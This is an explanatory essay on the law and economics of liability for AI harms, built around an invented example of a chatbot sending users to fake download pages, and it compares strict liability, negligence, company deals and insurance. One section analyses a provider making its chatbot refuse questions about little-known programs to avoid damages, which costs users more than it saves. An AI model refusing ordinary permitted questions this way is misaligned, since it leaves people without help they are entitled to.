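In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should make the party that could avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it. This party, the least-cost avoider, pays even if it did nothing wrong, because it can best decide whether prevention is worth the price.

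The law professor Catherine Sharkey has applied this idea to online marketplaces such as Amazon and then to AI. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) recommends combining product liability with regulation, as American law does for medical products. According to a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, her approach makes it less important to understand how an AI system works inside. A court wouldn't need to know why a chatbot chose a fake download page if it could establish who could have caught the link cheaply.

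Learned Hand's formula uses a similar comparison to decide who was careless, and he devised it to judge a victim. In January 1944, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Two other companies were responsible for the loose mooring. But the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat if he had been there to call them. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand held that the barge's owner could recover all of the collision damage but only two thirds of the loss from the sinking, so each of the three companies bore a third of that loss.

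Hand's formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss, while economists now usually compare it with the part of the loss that the precaution would prevent. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the two tests are somewhat different. The difference matters when several parties can take precautions. If a $200,000 warning would prevent half of a $300,000 expected loss, omitting it looks careless under Hand's wording but sensible under the modern test.

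Strict liability that always compensates victims in full gives them little financial reason to be careful. In theory, a negligence rule can make both sides careful. The company takes precautions to avoid paying, and the victim takes them because a company that took precautions doesn't have to cover the loss. But Dari Mattiacci and Parisi stress in *The Economics of Tort Law* that no liability rule can give every party perfect incentives.

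### An invented example

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot where to download a program. Criminals have planted fake pages, and without precautions the chatbot's answers lead to 1,000 compromises costing $1,000 each, or $1,000,000 in total. All the figures are invented.

| Precaution | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider checks links before the chatbot shows them | $150,000 | Prevents 70% of the loss |
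| The integrator shows a warning before a download | $80,000 | Halves the loss that remains |
| Users check each address themselves | $500,000 of their time | Prevents 80% of the loss that remains |
| The provider removes links after complaints | $20,000 | Prevents 30% of the loss |

To keep the example simple, leave removal after complaints out of every calculation except the one for the safe harbor.

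If nobody else acted, users would gain by checking, since it would cost them $500,000 and save them $800,000. But they think the risk is half as large as it is, so they expect to save only $400,000 and don't check.

The cheapest combination is for both companies to act and users to do nothing. The companies spend $230,000 and reduce the loss to $150,000, for a total of $380,000. If users also checked, they would spend $500,000 to reduce the loss by another $120,000. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explains that, in general, a company makes a design change once, while the cost of constant care by every user adds up.

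| Rule | Who acts | Precautions | Remaining loss | Who bears that loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users bear all losses | Nobody | $0 | $1,000,000 | Users | $1,000,000 |
| Safe harbor with removal after notice | Provider, after complaints | $20,000 | $700,000 | Users | $720,000 |
| Strict provider liability | Provider | $150,000 | $300,000 | Provider | $450,000 |
| Strict provider liability, with a deal | Provider and integrator | $230,000 | $150,000 | Provider | $380,000 |
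| Equal split between the two companies | Provider | $150,000 | $300,000 | Half each | $450,000 |
| Negligence | Provider and integrator | $230,000 | $150,000 | Users | $380,000 |

Under strict liability, the provider spends $150,000 to save $700,000. It would also save $150,000 if the integrator showed a warning, so it can offer the integrator between $80,000 and $150,000 to show one.

An equal split works less well because the integrator would pay the full $80,000 for its warning but get only half the benefit, $75,000, so it wouldn't show the warning. If the integrator bore 55% of the loss, both companies would act, but at 60% the provider wouldn't check links, and no court could measure shares that precisely. It would be easier to keep the equal split and have the provider contribute a little over $5,000 to the warning, which saves the provider $75,000 too.

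Under negligence, a company that omits its precaution pays for the losses that precaution would have prevented, so each company finds it cheaper to take it. The total cost is the same as under strict liability with a deal, but 150 users each bear a loss of $1,000.

Shavell mostly leaves such differences out of the basic comparison, because governments can redistribute income through taxes. That is a reasonable answer to inequality between rich and poor, but it doesn't help the 150 people who downloaded a fake program, because tax offices won't identify them. Those people would need insurance or a rule that makes the companies compensate them.

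If the integrator alone were liable and made no deal with the provider, the total would be $580,000. The integrator's warning costs less than the provider's link check, but that alone doesn't make the integrator the least-cost avoider.

### Deals between the provider and the integrator

Strict liability and negligence share the lowest total, $380,000, but strict liability reaches it only if the companies make a deal. Large providers may use their bargaining power to avoid paying. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, says in a model bill that developers of the most advanced models routinely use contracts to pass liability to downstream companies with limited ability to test those models. If a contract moved the whole loss to the integrator and the provider then stopped checking, the total would rise to $580,000.

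A deal is also harder if the provider has many customers. Suppose ten integrators share the loss equally and each shows a warning. A link check would then save each integrator $35,000, so none would pay the full $150,000 for it. At least five would have to contribute, and each would prefer the others to pay.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this problem with one provider and several competing downstream companies. A downstream company's cost per unit is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for safety errors, k is the company's own safety training, and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's training data fits each company's task less well, and β measures how quickly accidents fall with more training.

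The provider's training helps all its customers, but the provider negotiates a fee with each one separately and captures only part of the benefit. It may therefore invest too little in training, even if its customers would together be willing to pay for more. It invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by usage. Competition makes the downstream companies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

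A rule aimed only at integrators could backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider and a company that adapts the provider's AI. If the law sets a weak safety standard for the adapting company alone, the provider can spend less on safety because it knows that company must make up the difference. The final product can then be less safe than with no rule. In some cases, suitable standards for both improve safety and leave both better off.

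In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article in Fast Company Middle East, Laufer explains that "weak" means a standard no higher than the companies would have reached anyway, and that the model doesn't show whether liability is better than audits or taxes. Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect and attributes Laufer and colleagues' finding to how they model costs and bargaining. Their result is therefore a warning that integrator liability could reduce safety, but it doesn't prove that this happens in practice.

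### When courts misjudge care

Negligence loses its advantage if companies expect to pay for too few of the losses they could prevent. The integrator will show its warning only if it expects to pay for more than 53% of the losses the warning would prevent. The provider will keep checking links if it expects to pay for more than about 21% of the losses its check would prevent. If both expect to pay for a share between those figures, the provider still checks links but the integrator shows no warning, and the total rises to $450,000.

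Companies could easily expect to pay less than 53%, because many people wouldn't sue over $1,000 and some wouldn't have saved the chat. Jurors might also blame the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases. In one, a man followed an AI-written diet plan that a friend had given him, despite advice to see a doctor. After learning that the AI couldn't bear legal fault, participants put an average of 64% of the blame on the man. If courts blamed download users as heavily, the integrator would save only $54,000 by showing the warning.

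The experiment also suggests that some of this blame is first assigned to the AI. About a third of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. When Nguyen and colleagues told them that it couldn't be at fault, they often moved some of its share to the victim or the person who had prompted it. This happened in 73% of the relevant answers if we assume that the company that deployed the AI should have absorbed its whole share, and in 27% if we assume that everyone's share should have grown in proportion. The lower figure is better evidence that participants were unfair to victims, because proportional growth is a natural way to fill the gap. Unlike the participants, real jurors also hear witnesses and discuss the case with one another.

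Courts might instead demand too much. Suppose they found the provider negligent unless people reviewed every link, which would cost $400,000. The provider would probably keep its automatic check and pay the damages, because that would be cheaper. Negligence would then work much like strict liability, but with higher legal fees. A vague standard could do more harm, since a company that doesn't know which precautions are enough may overspend or stop answering questions.

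Better records would reduce these errors. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, studies AI that acts as a doctor and finds that the best rule depends on what the records can prove. If the records distinguish the AI's mistakes from a patient's failure to follow instructions, the law can make the developer pay for its own errors. Otherwise, making the developer pay enough to discourage errors also protects careless patients. Developers can exploit this because they design the records. For downloads, a company's record of its answers and checks should also show any warning the user dismissed.

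### When a company can't pay

Suppose the integrator is a small business with only $50,000. Under negligence it can lose at most $50,000, so it won't spend $80,000 on a warning, and the total is $450,000. Making the companies jointly liable for negligence wouldn't help, because the provider checked its links, so it isn't liable.

Joint and several liability would help under the equal split. If it made the provider cover what the integrator couldn't pay, the provider would save $150,000 by funding the warning, and the total would fall to $380,000. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this rule for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, but acknowledge that it could burden small developers.

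Careless victims may also have to cover part of a bankrupt company's share. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 1983 California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which the court divided an insolvent party's 50% share in proportion to the others' fault, so shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. California courts have applied the same method when one of the remaining parties was the injured person.

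If the provider were the one with too little money, strict provider liability could fail completely. With only $100,000 to lose, it wouldn't spend $150,000 on checks, and the total would return to $1,000,000. Requiring the provider by law to carry insurance could prevent this if the insurer insisted on the checks.

### When users grow careless

Full compensation could make users in the example ignore the warning, though it wouldn't change how often they check addresses, since they already don't. If half as many people heeded the warning, it would cost $80,000 and prevent only $75,000 of loss, so the companies would have no reason to show it. Victims of British bank scams showed little sign of recklessness after refunds became compulsory, but few people had heard of the rule. Reducing refunds for people who dismissed a clear warning would preserve some of the incentive to read it.

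The calculation is different for professionals. Suppose all the users worked for companies whose IT departments could block unfamiliar programs for a total of $50,000, with the same effect as checking every address. The cheapest combination would then be the blocking and the integrator's warning, at a total cost of $230,000, and the provider's link check would no longer be worth its cost. Choosing precautions is harder when a chatbot has both kinds of user, but the example is a good reason to leave more of the loss with companies that have their own security staff.

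*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert who decides whether to follow an AI's recommendation, which could harm a client, and who can pay to check it. If the expert is liable, they check as much as they should, but the AI developer doesn't invest in accuracy, because customers can't observe the investment and so won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the expert may check too little. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that expert liability can be desirable only if it leads to checking, and that developer liability becomes more attractive once the technology is accurate enough without supervision.

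Better checking by people can also make the AI less accurate, because a liable developer that pays for fewer errors spends less on preventing them. Let q be the chance that the risky option is harmful and H the size of the harm. In the model, a hallucinating AI recommends the risky option half the time. If nobody checks, the developer improves accuracy until the cost of a further improvement reaches qH/2. If the expert catches a share m of hallucinations, the developer stops when that cost reaches (1 − m)qH/2.

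De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the expert checked. This rule could work for a security consultant who keeps notes of tests, though courts would need proof of the checking. It would work badly for home users, because checking costs them far more than it saves once the companies have acted.

### When the provider refuses useful questions

A provider can also avoid liability by not answering. Suppose that 100,000 of the million questions concern little-known programs, and that answers to them cause $75,000 of the $300,000 loss left after the link check. Each answer saves the user search time worth $2. Under strict liability, the provider avoids $75,000 in damages by refusing these questions, but users lose time worth $200,000. The total cost rises from $450,000 to $575,000, or higher if some users then find the same fake pages through a search engine.

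If the provider could charge for these answers, it would charge 75 cents each to cover the damages, and users would gladly pay. It can't do this with a free chatbot, so strict liability encourages more refusals when the product is free.

Under negligence, the provider has less reason to refuse because it owes nothing for losses that occur despite a proper check. This advantage depends on the provider knowing in advance what courts will accept as proper. Tsoy finds that very strict safety requirements could have a more drastic effect, leading companies to stop using a model or driving its provider out of the market.

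### Models that anyone can download

If the provider instead releases an open-weight model, people can download it and run it on their own computers. The provider can't see their questions, check the links in the answers or withdraw every copy, and it might not know which integrator to pay for a warning. The total could therefore remain $1,000,000 even if the provider were strictly liable.

Suppose instead that the law made the integrator liable, and that the integrator could run the same link check for $150,000. It would run the check and show its warning, bringing the total back to $380,000. A person who runs the model without an integrator would not have this protection.

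The provider could still train the model before release to express doubt about unfamiliar addresses. If this training cost $50,000 and prevented 20% of the loss, it would be worthwhile for people who used the model alone, reducing the combined cost of training and losses from $1,000,000 to $850,000. It would add little for users of an integrator that already checked links.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects a special exemption for open-source AI. He compares it to the discredited idea that charities shouldn't have to pay for harm they cause, and argues that a generous act still calls for reasonable care. According to the ALI Adviser's summary of an article by Ramakrishnan, only negligence is flexible enough to cover the main ways AI developers could cause serious harm, including open-source releases. Negligence suits open-source models because a court can ask what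 the maker could have done before release, without having to hold the maker responsible for a check that only an integrator could perform.

Even so, most victims of a bad link would face the usual obstacle to recovering a purely financial loss. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to economic injury when a model behaves much like a person committing serious wrongdoing. That might cover a model that deliberately deceived someone, but probably not one that gave a wrong web address by mistake.

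### What insurers cover

Insurance can weaken the incentives any of these rules create. If a strictly liable provider paid the same premium whether or not it checked links, it would save $150,000 by not checking, and the insurer would bear the extra losses. An insurer can restore the incentive by charging much less to companies that check. According to Jotwell, Sharkey expects liability insurers to collect information about AI risks from many policyholders and to enforce safety standards. Insurers can do this only if they are willing to cover those risks.

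Some insurers have instead moved to exclude AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. General liability policies mainly cover injury, damaged property and harms such as defamation, so the Verisk exclusions matter less for stolen money than an exclusion in a professional or cyber policy would.

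Whether a victim's own insurance covers a loss often depends on who made the payment. Crime policies commonly exclude money that the policyholder handed over voluntarily, or cover it only up to a low limit as "social engineering". In *Mississippi Silicon Holdings v. Axis* (2021), employees approved payments of about $1 million to a criminal posing as a supplier. The company's policy covered up to $1 million for computer transfer fraud but $100,000 for social engineering, and a federal appeals court allowed only the smaller amount.

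The same bad download could therefore lead to different insurance results. If malware let a thief move money out of the dental practice's account, the practice could argue that it was computer fraud. If the thief used the hacked email account to send a fake invoice and the bookkeeper paid it, the insurer would probably treat the payment as voluntary. If the insurer applied the lower limit, the practice would bear most of a large loss, even if its policy mentioned fraud.
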